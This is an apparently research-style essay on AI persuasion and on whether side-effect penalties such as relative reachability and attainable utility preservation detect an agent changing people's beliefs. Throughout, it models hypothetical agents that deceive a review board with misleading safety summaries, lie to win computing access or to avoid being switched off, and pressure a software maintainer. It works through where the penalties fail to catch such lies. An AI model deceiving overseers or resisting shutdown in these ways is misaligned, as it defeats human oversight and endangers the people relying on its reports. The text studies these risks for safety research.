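Public consultations are an obvious target because anyone can contribute. In 2019 Max Weiss, then a student at Harvard, used a language model to write comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme and submitted 1,001 of them through the federal website. They made up more than half of all the comments. People he asked to distinguish them from human comments did no better than guessing. The site accepted the comments, but he later withdrew them, so it is unknown whether they would have influenced anyone.

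Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner (2023) sent more than 7,000 American state legislators about 32,000 emails, some written by students and the rest by GPT-3. The legislators answered the GPT-3 emails almost as often as the students' emails, with a difference of less than two percentage points. The study measured replies rather than votes, but legislators who use their mail to judge what constituents want would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

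Writing with AI seems to have changed some official decisions outside the laboratory. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that complaints written with AI were 9 percentage points more likely to win compensation than those people wrote themselves. That may be fair, if the AI helped people with good cases to explain them.

An experiment in the same survey is closer to the case of the review board that reads a misleading safety summary. In it, 108 people did realistic half-hour tasks, with 40,000 words of documents to check their answers against and a $30 incentive to get them right. An AI that tried to cause errors raised their error rate by 40 percentage points. The effect is large, but the study was small and had no human saboteur for comparison, and a real board would have several members and more than half an hour.

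Boards may also delegate some of the reading to AI. Pangram Labs, which makes software for detecting AI text, estimated in 2025 that AI had fully written 21% of the peer reviews for a leading machine-learning conference. Such software makes mistakes, but the practice is clearly common. If boards also use AI this way, how easily one model can persuade another will matter for official decisions.

In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) at the Shanghai AI Laboratory tested how well AI models can persuade. The subjects in their new experiments were also models, so the results don't directly measure effects on people. In one experiment, ten models shifted a simulated voter's stance in the intended direction in 82–99% of attempts. In another, they manipulated votes in 65–94% of attempts. Liu and colleagues attribute the subjects' susceptibility to training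 that rewards models for pleasing whoever they are talking to. After extra training, two smaller models shifted their opinions 62% and 49% less.

The success rates with humans are much lower, so the simulated rates are a poor basis for estimating how an electorate would behave. The simulated rates are relevant to an agency that lets a model summarise submissions or recommend an outcome. An agent trying to influence that agency might only have to persuade the model, and it could study the model's weaknesses beforehand on a copy.

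Some decisions depend on one person. In open-source software, whose code anyone may inspect and reuse, a maintainer decides which changes to accept. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported a test in which an AI agent used false identities to pressure a maintainer, who refused. One refusal is weak evidence about how most people would respond, but it illustrates that pressure is often easy to resist, particularly for someone whose job includes refusing requests.

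Humans have succeeded with similar pressure. In the XZ Utils case, discovered in March 2024, someone using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years contributing useful code to a compression tool found on many Linux systems. Other accounts, probably fake, complained that its overworked maintainer was too slow. He eventually shared control of the project, and Jia Tan added a back door. An engineer noticed it before it had spread widely, partly because logins were taking about half a second too long. The back door left very little physical trace, and the important change, the maintainer's growing trust in Jia Tan, had happened much earlier.

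### From the laboratory to ordinary life

The International AI Safety Report found little systematic evidence, as of February 2026, that AI manipulation was widespread in the real world or more effective than manipulation by humans. AI companies had investigated influence operations that used their models and found that few people shared the content. Only about 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media was AI-generated. These findings fit the prediction by Simon, Altay and Mercier that making false content easier to produce would make little difference.

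One reason for the gap is that getting a message in front of people often costs more than writing it. Outside an experiment, people also hear competing views and have more to lose by changing their minds, and they may not want to spend 14 minutes arguing about policy with a chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues raised this last problem in 2025, although their participants averaged seven exchanges when two would have earned the same fee.

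Distribution costs matter less for an assistant that people already consult. About 700 million people were using ChatGPT every week by the time of the Safety Report. They bring their own questions, often ask for advice, and may return many times. Hackenburg and colleagues note that political campaigns and covert influence operations now reportedly use AI to hold text conversations, so the field evidence may change quickly.

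Laboratory experiments could underestimate AI's persuasive power as well as overestimate it. The main experiments used strangers and usually short conversations, while Bengio and colleagues report that people find AI more persuasive after longer and more personal interactions. A model might also learn manipulative habits from training on users' approval. No published experiment has measured how much a trusted assistant pursuing a harmful goal could do over several years, and it is hard to see how anyone could run one ethically.

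On present evidence, the laboratory figures are best read as estimates of what AI can do when people pay attention, and the field evidence as a measure of how often anyone has got that attention so far. Neither is a good estimate of what a capable agent with access to millions of regular users could do.

### What catastrophe would require

To change a mass decision, an agent would need a large audience at the right moment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten million people vote and one side leads by 51% to 49%. To win, the other side must persuade just over 100,000 of the leading side's voters to switch. If one conversation in ten changes a vote, that takes about a million conversations. If only one in fifty does, because most of the effect has worn off by polling day, it takes about five million, or one with every second voter.

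A million conversations would be a huge task for canvassers but a small one for a popular chatbot. The effort must also be one-sided, because much of the effect on voters may cancel out if both parties use equally persuasive AI. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies supplying the models would still have a great deal of power, since they could decide what their models will and won't argue for. If a single system favoured one side in its conversations with everyone, nothing would offset its influence unless people noticed the bias.

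A changed vote would lead to catastrophe only if the winner did something disastrous that the loser would not have done, and courts, legislatures and later elections failed to stop it. None of the experiments measures those steps, so a shift of 13 points in opinion about British policy is not a measure of the risk that a democracy will collapse.

Changing a small group's decision takes less persuasion. Suppose a board of five is about to reject a dangerous project by three votes to two. If an agent has an independent 10% chance of changing each opponent's mind, it has a 27% chance of changing at least one and reversing the decision. If it could try this with 20 such boards, it would almost certainly succeed with at least one. This would lead to a catastrophe only if a single approval were enough to cause one, as it might be for a laboratory that works on dangerous viruses, and if the harm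 happened before anyone could revoke the approval. The 10% figure is a guess because the experiments mostly involve members of the public, and expert reviewers might be much harder to persuade.

Modest persuasive effects could become more dangerous if people have less time to make decisions. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade, and illustrates this by imagining past events happening ten times faster. In that scenario, the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His advisers would have little chance to check a forged report, and it would hardly matter if most of the report's effect on him disappeared within ten months, because he would already have acted.

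## What penalties on changes of state register when a belief changes

Some impact measures penalise changes in the state of the world. Whether the penalty changes when an agent changes someone's mind depends on what the designers include in the description of a state and how they calculate the difference between states.

### Beliefs in the description of the world

When someone comes to think that the tap water is poisonous, their brain changes physically, so a description of every particle in the world would include the new belief. But the belief would be a tiny part of that description. Suppose a lie changed the mind of everyone on Earth about one yes-or-no question, which is one bit of information for each of about 8 billion people. A litre of air holds roughly 27 billion trillion molecules, which is more than 3 trillion for each changed bit. Storing a belief takes many molecules, but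 even at a billion per person, the total would be less than a thousandth of the number that a cough displaces.

Krakovna puts this problem at the top of her list of doubts about impact measures. She expects a value-agnostic measure, applied to the real world, to respond mostly to things nobody cares about, such as escaping heat, convection currents and the positions of air molecules. The penalty would then be about as high for a harmless act as for a catastrophic one.

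Designers therefore have to leave things out. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* treats incomplete models as inevitable, since no modelling technique can handle everything in a complex setting. Beliefs are among the easiest things to omit. In *Epistemic Side Effects*, Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith (2023) point out that research on side effects has concentrated on physical ones, and that the usual reward functions depend on the state of the environment and not on anyone's beliefs about it. They suspect that harmful changes of belief may be more dangerous than physical side effects and harder to avoid, because beliefs are largely unobservable.

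One of their experiments shows that a small physical change can cause a harmful false belief. In a simulated kitchen, a warning sign stands in the middle of a wet floor. The simulated person can see the sign but not the water. A robot with no reason to consider the person takes the shortest route and knocks the sign down. The person then assumes the floor is dry, slips, and loses 10 points. A robot whose reward included the person's welfare, but which treated the person as able to see everything, made the same mistake. It would have lost 2 points by walking around the sign.

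A penalty on changes of state can miss a belief becoming false, even when the state includes people's beliefs as well as physical facts. Klassen and colleagues note that an agent can make a true belief false by changing the world without the believer knowing. If an agent contaminates a well and tells nobody, the residents still believe that the water is clean, but now they are wrong. If the state has one entry for the water and another for the belief, only the water entry changes. A measure that counts changed entries would therefore score this lower than contaminating the well and warning everyone, because the warning also changes the belief entry.

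### Billions of questions

Armstrong and Levinstein deal with the particles by describing the world more coarsely. Designers choose millions or billions of varied questions, about matters such as the night-time brightness at the South Pole or the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io, and treat two worlds as the same if all the answers are the same. Each possible list of answers defines a "cell", a group of worlds that the measure does not distinguish. One version of the penalty is:

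R = max |P(V | X) − P(V | ¬X)|

Here V is a list of answers, X means somebody has switched the AI on, and ¬X means nobody has. R is the largest change that switching on the AI makes to the probability of any one cell. The AI only needs to estimate R from its own predictions, so nobody has to measure the brightness at the South Pole. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of questions, so an AI looking for a loophole has to satisfy a vast number of constraints at once.

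This approach has an advantage for detecting persuasion. If a lie about the water supply changes what people do, it will also change bottled water sales, doctor visits and the words in local newspapers. Among billions of questions, some would probably have different answers as a result, even if the designers had never thought about water.

How much R rises depends on how predictable the other answers were. Suppose there are 11 yes-or-no questions, and that without the AI each answer is as unpredictable as a coin toss. Each of the 2,048 cells then has a probability of 1/2,048. If the AI tells a lie that makes one answer certain, half of the cells become impossible and the rest double in probability, so the largest change is 1/2,048, or about 0.0005. With 30 such questions, it is less than one in a billion. If all the other answers had been certain beforehand, the largest change from the same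 lie would have been 0.5.

The formula is much better suited to an AI that takes over the world and determines all the answers, since a single cell would go from almost impossible to almost certain. Armstrong and Levinstein designed it with that kind of AI in mind. They say softer versions of the maximum could also work.

Naiff and Goel rewrite the idea as a list of numerical features and take the largest difference in any one of them. Extra questions then no longer dilute a changed belief, but only the largest change counts. If the agent's task already changes one feature by 5 units, the agent can change every other feature by up to 5 units without increasing the penalty, and some of those features might be beliefs. Somebody also has to choose the units, and so decide how many deceived voters are equivalent to a given change of air pressure in Dhaka.

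Designers could add variables that measure beliefs, such as the share of a town that trusts its water authority. That would probably help, but it conflicts with Armstrong and Levinstein's condition that no variable on the list should depend too directly on whether the AI is on. The condition rules out the AI's own electricity use, for example, but could allow the whole county's if the AI's share is lost in the noise. When an AI answers questions, its users' beliefs depend on it about as directly as its electricity use does. Measuring beliefs across the whole county would avoid this problem, but it would also hide a change of mind among the five members of a review board.

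Choosing such questions also requires knowing what matters to people. A designer would have no reason to list public trust in the water authority ahead of the number of left-handed residents without knowing that people rely on water tests to stay healthy. Naiff and Goel conclude that designers have to specify what is relevant to humans to measure impact at all. This makes the measure less value-agnostic, though perhaps only slightly, because it is much easier to know that trust matters than to know how much trust people ought to have, or in whom.

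### Counting the states the agent has lost

Relative reachability replaces the question of how different two states are with the question of what the agent can still bring about from each of them. It comes from Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, who begin by giving every pair of states a number for how easily the agent can get from one to the other:

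reach(x; y) = max E[γᴺ]

N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from state x to state y. E is the expected value, which is needed when the outcome of an action is uncertain, and the maximum means that the agent uses its best policy, or rule for choosing actions, for reaching y. The discount γ is usually slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a state scores 1 if the agent is already in it, 0.99 if it is one step away, about 0.90 if it is ten steps away, and 0 if the agent can never reach it. The score is the value of being in x to an agent whose only reward is 1 point for reaching y, when each step of delay reduces that reward by 1%.

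The deviation measure is the average loss of reachability across all states:

d(sₜ, bₜ) = (1/|S|) Σ max(reach(bₜ; s) − reach(sₜ; s), 0)

S is the set of possible states, and |S| is the number of them. For each state s, the formula subtracts the reachability of s from the agent's actual state sₜ from its reachability from the baseline bₜ. Taking the maximum with 0, which the paper calls truncation, turns negative differences into 0, so a state that has become easier to reach cannot offset one that has become harder to reach.

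Averaging over all states fixes a problem with a simpler measure, which was based only on how hard it would be to return to the baseline. Under that measure, any irreversible act scores 1, the maximum, so an agent that has broken one vase gets no further penalty for breaking a hundred more. An agent that had told one lasting lie could likewise tell others without adding to its penalty. Krakovna and colleagues compared the measures in a gridworld, a very simple simulation on a grid of squares, where the agent has to push a box out of its way. It can push the box in two directions, both irreversible, but one leaves the box stuck in a corner. Agents with the simpler measure pushed it into the corner whichever baseline the researchers used, while agents with relative reachability almost always avoided this.

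The paper gives an example with two vases, each either whole or broken, which makes four states. If γ is 1, so that delay does not matter, breaking one vase makes two of the four states unreachable, the one in which both vases are whole and the one in which only the other vase is broken. The score is therefore 2/4. Breaking the second vase afterwards adds only 1/4, because it makes just one more state unreachable.

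### A model of a town and its water tests

In an invented model, an agent can change a belief as well as physical things. The state has 11 yes-or-no features. Ten are physical, such as whether a vase is whole and whether a gate is open, and the last is whether a town's residents accept accurate tests of their water. That makes 2¹¹ = 2,048 states. Each action flips one feature, and the discount factor γ is 0.99.

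Suppose the agent breaks the vase and nobody can repair it. The 1,024 states with a whole vase can no longer be reached. From the baseline, the agent could have reached each of them in as many steps as there were other features to flip. Each of the ten other features contributes a factor of 1 if it already matches and 0.99 if it must be flipped, so the lost reachabilities add up to (1 + 0.99)¹⁰, or about 974. Dividing by the 2,048 states gives an average loss of 0.476. The 1,024 states with a broken vase are now one step closer, but truncation discards that gain.

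If the agent instead persuades the residents to reject accurate tests permanently, the same calculation gives the same score. If the agent could persuade them to accept the tests again in one step, the states in which they accept them would be only one step further away. Each of those states would lose 1% of its reachability, and the score would fall to 0.0048.

| What the agent does | Score |
|---|---|
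| Breaks the vase for good | 0.476 |
| Makes residents reject accurate tests for good | 0.476 |
| Makes doubtful residents accept accurate tests for good | 0.476 |
| Makes residents reject accurate tests, but could win them back in 100 steps | 0.301 |
| Makes residents reject accurate tests, but could win them back in one step | 0.0048 |
| Changes the belief in any of these ways, when the description omits it | 0 |

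So relative reachability can detect a changed belief, provided the belief is in the description. It also does so immediately, before anyone falls ill, which is an improvement on measures that respond only to physical damage.

But the score is no higher for a deceived town than for a broken vase, which limits what designers can do with λ, the weight on the penalty. Some useful tasks require an irreversible change. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. If such a task earns 10 points, the agent will do it only if λ is below about 21, because 21 × 0.476 is about 10. At that setting, the agent will also permanently deceive the town whenever doing so earns it more than 10 points. The penalty for a lie that it could undo in one step is only a tenth of a point.

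The third row of the table may show the most awkward result. An agent that teaches people about water tests so well that nobody can mislead them again makes the 1,024 states in which they reject the tests unreachable. Because the formula doesn't distinguish true beliefs from false ones, this agent receives the same penalty as one that permanently deceives people. The penalty is a hundred times larger than it would be if the agent could undo its lesson in a single step.

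A low score for a reversible change can make sense, since a belief that people drop easily is usually less serious than one they keep for life. But "reversible" here means reversible by the agent. An agent that would need 100 steps to correct the residents' belief receives a penalty of 0.301, while a more skilful persuader that would need one step receives about a sixtieth of that for the same lie, even though the residents are equally wrong in both cases. The penalty is low because the agent *could* correct the lie, whether or not it ever does. The residents' doctors and water authority may have no way of convincing them, much as vaccinators in Pakistan struggled after the CIA's scheme.

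### When the scores change

In the model, the belief has no effect on what the agent can do with the ten physical features. If residents who reject the tests also refused to let anyone near the pipes, the pumps and the reservoir, and this permanently froze five of those features, the lie would make far more states unreachable. Its score would rise to about 0.93, almost twice the score for the vase. This is probably the best argument for using relative reachability to detect harmful persuasion, because a belief on which many other things depend can score highly without anyone telling the agent that it is important.

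However, it works only when the false belief hinders the agent. If the lie makes residents open every gate and hand over the keys to the pumping station, the agent can reach many physical states more easily. Truncation discards those gains, so the extra access adds nothing to the score.

The penalty for the same lie also shrinks as the agent loses other options. If the vase is already broken for good when the agent tells its permanent lie, the penalty is 0.239 instead of 0.476, because half the states were already gone and the lie removes half of the rest.

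Irrelevant factors can return in this way. Suppose that even a harmless action permanently changes ten trivial things in the description, such as whether a particular match has been burnt. Ignoring discounting for simplicity, the harmless action scores 0.9990, and adding a permanent lie raises the score only to 0.9995. Air molecules may cause less trouble than matches, because no agent could put them back in a chosen arrangement whether it acted or not. Those arrangements are therefore about equally unreachable from both states.

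Relative reachability is also hard to compute because it needs a number for every pair of states. The water model has about 4 million pairs, and with 30 features instead of 11 it would have more than a billion billion. Krakovna and colleagues say that the exact measure is not tractable for anything more complex than a gridworld, and suggest using a set of representative states instead. The penalty would then depend on whether the designers had thought to include states in which people trust accurate tests.

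In the paper's experiments, the agent began by assuming that it could not get from any state to any other, and revised this as it saw transitions happen. Applied to a town, that method would treat a false belief as permanent until the agent had seen the residents change their minds back. An agent that had practised talking people into and out of a belief would therefore face a lower penalty than one that had never tried. None of the paper's gridworlds included anyone's beliefs, so there are no experimental results on this.

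### Weighting the states

An obvious repair is to give more important states more weight. Krakovna and colleagues suggest this, perhaps with weights learned from human feedback, because people care more about being able to reach some states than others.

In the water model, designers might give the 1,024 states in which residents accept accurate tests nine times as much weight as the others. The penalty is then 0.856 for a permanent lie, 0.477 for the broken vase and 0.095 for a permanent lesson, which is the ranking most people would want.

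Weighting the states only slightly raises the score of a lie that the agent could undo in one step, from 0.0048 to 0.0086. No choice of weights can take it above 0.01, because if the agent can return to the baseline in one step, every state is at most one step further away than it was. No state then loses more than 1% of its reachability, so the weighted average loss can't exceed 0.01. A designer could make delays matter more by lowering γ. At γ = 0.5, with equal weights, a lie that takes one step to undo scores half as much as a permanent one, instead of a hundredth. But the same is true of closing a gate that the agent could reopen, so the measure would also heavily penalize many trivial and temporary changes.

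Whoever sets the weights also has to know which water tests are accurate. That may be easy for water but harder for the causes of a recession, where designers who wanted to protect true beliefs might end up protecting their own. If the weights came from continuing human feedback, the agent could influence the people giving it.

Rohin Shah and colleagues have proposed a way for an agent to learn such preferences without asking anyone. As Krakovna and colleagues describe it, the method assumes that people have already arranged the world roughly as they like it, so the agent can learn what matters from the state in which it starts. For example, an intact vase in a busy room suggests that people have taken care not to break it. The inference is much weaker for beliefs, which people may not have chosen. If years of propaganda had made a belief common in a town, an agent using this method might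 conclude that the residents wanted to keep it.

### Preserving future tasks

In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) give a different reason for counting options. They argue that side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. An agent that breaks a vase today cannot put flowers in it tomorrow. They therefore give the agent an additional reward for being able to complete a future task that it does not yet know. Each possible task is to reach a particular state, and in the basic version all states are equally likely to be the goal.

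This reward gives the agent a reason to take food away from a person who is about to eat it, because once the food is eaten, the agent can no longer do any future task that involves it. The reward might also give the agent a reason to stop people from making up their minds, because every settled opinion rules out tasks that require a different one.

To prevent this, the method compares the agent with an imaginary second agent that starts from the baseline, the state the world would be in if the first agent had done nothing. The real agent gets credit for a task only once both have reached the goal. If it needs n steps and the other needs n′, the credit is γ raised to the larger of the two numbers. For example, if γ is 0.99 and a task would take three steps from the actual state but one from the baseline, the credit is 0.99³, or 0.970. Inaction would have earned 0.990, so the agent loses 0.020.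 If the task would be impossible from the baseline, the agent gets no credit for it whatever it does, so it has no reason to interfere.

The researchers tested this in gridworlds. In one, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person. The agent without the comparison took the dish off the belt, while the agent with the comparison left it alone. The researchers also used puzzles in which an agent collects coins and can push boxes into places from which it can't retrieve them. An ordinary agent caused two side effects per episode with two boxes and three with three. An exact version of the new method caused none with two boxes but ran out of memory with three. A neural network that approximated it caused about half a side effect per episode with two boxes and one with three.

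None of this changes the scores in the water tests. Krakovna and colleagues show that in a deterministic world, where every action has a single certain outcome, the future-task reward creates the same incentives as relative reachability. The permanent lie still receives the same penalty as breaking the vase, and the lie that the agent could undo in one step still receives a hundredth of that penalty. Their proof that the comparison removes the incentive to interfere also covers only deterministic worlds, and people's responses to arguments are not that predictable.

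The choice of tasks is more promising. The researchers suggest that designers could learn from human feedback which future tasks are likely, instead of treating all states alike. Those tasks might include warning a town that its reservoir is contaminated, which might be much harder for an agent that had taught the residents to ignore water tests. Unlike a plain count of states, this penalty would be connected to why the belief matters.

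Even so, the agent is the one who must perform the task. Suppose the agent has convinced the residents that everyone except the agent is lying to them. It can now warn them about the reservoir faster than before, so by this measure it has lost nothing, although the water authority can no longer warn them at all. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) makes the general point that the future-task method protects the agent's own options. Whose options are protected hardly matters for a vase, since a vase that is broken for the agent is broken for everyone, but it matters a great deal for a belief, which the agent may still be able to change when nobody else can.

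### Limiting what the agent perceives

Krakovna has suggested that irrelevant factors might matter less if the agent could not perceive them. An agent that can't detect air molecules, like a person, can't tell apart two rooms that differ only in the positions of those molecules. But she also noted that people cannot perceive some things that matter very much to them, such as an odourless poisonous gas, so designers may not want to restrict an agent to human senses.

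Sensors too coarse to detect air molecules also can't detect the state of a person's brain, so the agent must infer beliefs from what people say and do. The penalty can be only as accurate as those inferences. For example, a resident may tell the agent that she trusts the water tests because she is polite or tired of the conversation, and still buy bottled water.

A designer might welcome this and go further by giving the agent no representation of beliefs. An agent that cannot model what people think cannot deliberately plan to change it, which would rule out some of the more elaborate kinds of deception. The agent would also be a poor teacher or medical adviser, since both jobs depend on noticing what the other person has misunderstood.

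An agent can learn which messages persuade people without representing why they work. For example, an agent that writes safety summaries for a review board may learn, after enough decisions, that the board approves them more often when they leave out failed tests. The omission works because it gives the board members a false belief. But the agent's description of the world need contain only documents and approvals, so that belief would add nothing to the penalty.

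## What penalties on the agent's own power register when it persuades

A penalty can measure what the agent gains from the board's false belief rather than the belief itself. If persuading people gets an agent more computers, more money or less supervision, a penalty on the agent's own power will register the gain, even if the description of the world contains only documents and approvals. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) is the best-known penalty of this kind. Alex Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli set it out in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019).

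### From goals to a penalty

AUP uses a set of auxiliary goals, which are separate from the agent's task. Each is a reward function, such as one that gives a point for every step the agent spends in a particular place. For each goal, the agent estimates its attainable utility, the most reward it could collect if it took a given action now and then pursued only that goal. Researchers write this as Qᵢ(s, a), for goal i, state s and action a. If a goal gives 1 point per step and each step of delay reduces a reward by 10%, the total is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10.

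The agent then makes the same estimate for a₀, the action of doing nothing, and compares the two. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, write the penalty as a sum over all the auxiliary goals:

Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, a₀)|

The units of reward are arbitrary, and doubling them all would double this sum without changing anything the agent does. AUP therefore divides by a scale. If all rewards are positive, a natural choice is the total attainable utility under inaction:

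Scale(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s, a₀)

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

R is the reward for the agent's actual task, and λ sets the weight of the penalty as before.

AUP takes the absolute value of each change in the agent's ability, so it penalises gains as well as losses. Relative reachability ignores gains, which is why it missed the case where deceived residents hand over the keys to their pumping station. AUP would penalise the ability the agent gains from those keys.

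The auxiliary goals need not resemble anything people want. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), calls it surprising that even randomly generated goals made agents behave cautiously while still doing their tasks. In 2021 he told the AXRP podcast that a single uninformative goal was enough in later work with larger environments, and that the agent sometimes did better at its task than an agent with no penalty. He explains informally that an agent's abilities to achieve different goals tend to rise and fall together. A destroyed agent can't achieve anything, and a faster one can do most things better. A change in an agent's ability to pursue a few arbitrary goals therefore roughly measures a change in its power.

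### Two reports and two lies

Suppose an agent writes safety summaries for a review board and has five auxiliary goals, all unrelated to the board. In this example, with invented numbers, each goal is worth 10 points if the agent does nothing, so the scale is their sum, 50. Writing any report loses the agent a tenth of a point because it takes time. A lie that wins the agent access to new computers would let it earn 1.6 points a step instead of 1, and a lie that leads the board to shut it down would leave it with nothing.

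| What the agent does | Attainable utility for each goal | Total change | Penalty after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submits an honest report | 9.9 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Submits a misleading report | 9.9 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Tells a lie that wins it new access | 16 | 30 | 0.6 |
| Tells a lie that gets it shut down | 0 | 50 | 1.0 |

The honest and misleading reports get the same penalty, although the misleading one may put a dangerous laboratory next to a town. The lie with the highest penalty may do the least harm, because the board has caught it. AUP penalizes a lie for its effect on the agent's power, so harm to the victims counts only if it changes that power in turn.

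Adjusting λ doesn't make the agent write the honest report. Suppose the misleading report earns 10 points because it usually wins approval, the honest one earns 6, and doing nothing earns 0. The agent prefers the misleading report at every λ below 1,000. Above that it does nothing, because the honest report is worse than doing nothing once λ passes 600.

A designer might add goals about beliefs, one giving a point for every step in which the board believes the laboratory is safe and another giving a point for every step in which it believes the opposite. If the board is undecided and the agent could convince it of either in one step, each goal is worth 9 under inaction, because the agent misses the first point. The misleading report raises the "safe" goal to 10 and leaves the "unsafe" goal at 9, since the agent could still change the board's mind at the next step. The honest report does the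 reverse. Each report now has a penalty of 1.5/68, or 0.022. If the reports changed the board's mind permanently, the opposing goal would fall to 0 and both penalties would rise to 0.154.

Keeping only the goal that favours the true belief makes the two reports' penalties differ, but sometimes the honest report gets the higher one. This happens while the board's mind is still easy to change, because the honest report raises that goal's value from 9 to 10 and the misleading report leaves it at 9. To choose that goal, the designer would also have to know whether the laboratory is safe, which is what the board is trying to find out.

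AUP does much better when an agent lies to avoid being switched off. Suppose the operators are 95% likely to switch the agent off if it does nothing, so each of the original five goals is worth only 0.5. If the agent talks them out of it, each goal is worth 10, and the penalty is 47.5/2.5, or 19. That is about 32 times the penalty for the lie that got it new computers. In one of the original experiments, the operators would switch the agent off by default. Turner told AXRP that the AUP agent let this happen at many penalty sizes, though an agent with only the task reward would not.

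This would be useful protection, because an AI that deceives its overseers to take control is among the dangers that AI safety researchers fear most. But in the same interview, Turner distinguished being able to switch an agent off from being free of its manipulation. He did not think AUP really helped with manipulation, except by discouraging an agent from gaining power and so from manipulating people to get it.

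### The argument that power is what matters

That exception would cover most of the danger if agents caused catastrophes mainly by seeking power, as Turner proposed in *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture*. The conjecture holds that if an agent's goal conflicts with what people want, the best plan for achieving that goal tends to be catastrophic because gaining power helps the agent achieve it.

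The case for penalizing an agent's own power rests on two claims. The first is that people who still control their future can expect it to go reasonably well. The second is that an agent realistically has a reason to take that control only if doing so gives it power to pursue its own goals. If both are true, removing the reward for gaining power would remove the main reason for catastrophic plans, and designers would not have to specify what people value.

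To support the first claim, Turner distinguishes two kinds of catastrophe. A *value-specific* catastrophe is bad only for agents with particular goals. For example, tying a shoelace is a catastrophe for an agent that values only universes in which nobody has ever tied one. An *objective* catastrophe, such as an asteroid strike, destroys many different agents' ability to get what they want. He thinks most human catastrophes are objective, since people who still have energy, resources and time can usually make something good out of a bad situation.

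AUP measures only the agent's power, so linking human power to it takes a further step. Turner argued on AXRP that if an agent remains able to do the right thing and can still be corrected, this limits how much people can lose, because they can notice the mistake and give the agent a better goal. He agreed with the interviewer, Daniel Filan, that AUP is therefore more useful the more willing the agent is to accept correction.

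Persuasion can break this link between the agent's abilities and people's. An agent that has deceived a town about its water could still tell the residents the truth, but they would have to ask for it, and they don't know anything is wrong.

The conjecture also doesn't imply that an agent without a power motive would be safe. One reader of Turner's post compared the conjecture to saying that people teleported to the moon tend to die from lack of oxygen. That is true, but giving them oxygen would not save them. Suppose the review-board agent earns 12 points for the lie that wins new computers and 10 for the misleading report. With no penalty, it tells the lie. At λ = 5, the lie nets 9 and the misleading report nets 9.95, so the penalty stops the agent from gaining power, but the agent still deceives the board by submitting the misleading report.

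The AI safety researcher Michael Cohen objected that an agent could win a kind of trust that is useful only for its main goal, without changing its attainable utility for other goals. Turner replied that taking over the world would make the agent's existence more secure and so raise its attainable utility for those goals too. His reply is plausible for a takeover but less convincing when the agent wants one signature from a review board, which need not make the agent more secure.

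How strongly agents would seek power is also in doubt. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that power would help with many goals, but points out that agents may not seek everything that would help them. He could use more money, for example, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Predicting a catastrophe requires showing that many AI agents would seek power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. He argues that neither the informal arguments nor the mathematical theorems, including Turner's, show this.

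In one of Thorstad's examples, GPT-4o was asked to imagine being a superintelligent computer told to cure cancer as fast as possible, and it refused to infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. A chat answer is weak evidence of what an agent does when working on a task, so the question remains open. But his distinction is useful for judging AUP. If he is right, AUP guards against a less likely danger than Turner supposed, and more of the remaining risk comes from accidents and misuse. Even if he is wrong and AUP is more valuable, it still doesn't distinguish the misleading report from the honest one.

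### A trauma that affects only people

Turner considers a psychologically traumatic event that leaves people unable to get what they want but has no effect on trout or AIs. This is a difficult case for his view because it seems to be a catastrophe only for human values. He answers that it shows how delicate human minds are, and that human goals are no more delicate than before. Traumatised people would also be worse at surviving, making red cubes or looking at blue things, so they have lost power of every kind.

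This seems right as a defence of the distinction, and it also describes well what AUP would miss. The event is assumed to leave the AI's abilities unchanged, so all five auxiliary goals are still worth 10 and the penalty is zero, apart from any small amount for the effort of causing the event. The country that can no longer correct its errors could be a similar case. Its people would struggle to pursue almost any goal, while an AI with its own sensors and records might lose nothing.

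A defender of AUP could reply that the AI would be affected in practice, since people run the power stations, repair the data centres and can switch the AI off. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the operators will switch it off, so each goal is worth 8 under inaction. If the trauma disables them, each goal is worth 10, and the penalty is 10/40, or 0.25. AUP would therefore penalise an attack on the AI's own overseers, but it might not penalise the same attack on people in another country who never had any control over the AI.

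The penalty also shrinks as the overseers come to trust the agent. If they had only a 1% chance of switching it off, disabling them would raise each goal from 9.9 to 10. The penalty would be about 0.01, the same as for writing a report. An agent that has already persuaded its overseers to leave it alone can therefore do them further harm with almost no penalty.

Measuring people's attainable utility directly would avoid some of these problems. But Turner told AXRP that it is hard even to specify what actions a human can take, and that he didn't know how to deal with the difficulties.

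### What human disapproval adds

AUP has one indirect source of information about human values. An agent that has been switched off can't achieve any of its auxiliary goals, so AUP heavily penalizes actions likely to make people switch it off. Turner has argued that this makes AUP partly sensitive to human values, even though nobody writes them down. He told AXRP that people react when they dislike what an agent does, and that he hoped the penalty would reflect their reaction.

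He had also considered changing the baseline, which is what counts as doing nothing. In the new baseline, the agent would ask its engineers to inspect its plan and then wait a month or two. If they disliked the plan, they would shut the agent down. Going ahead without asking would then give the agent far more power than the baseline, and AUP would penalise the difference.

The weakness of relying on disapproval is that people must first find out what the agent has done. Let p be the chance that the board discovers the misleading report and immediately shuts the agent down. Each goal is then worth (1 − p) × 9.9, and the penalty is:

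1 − 0.99 × (1 − p)

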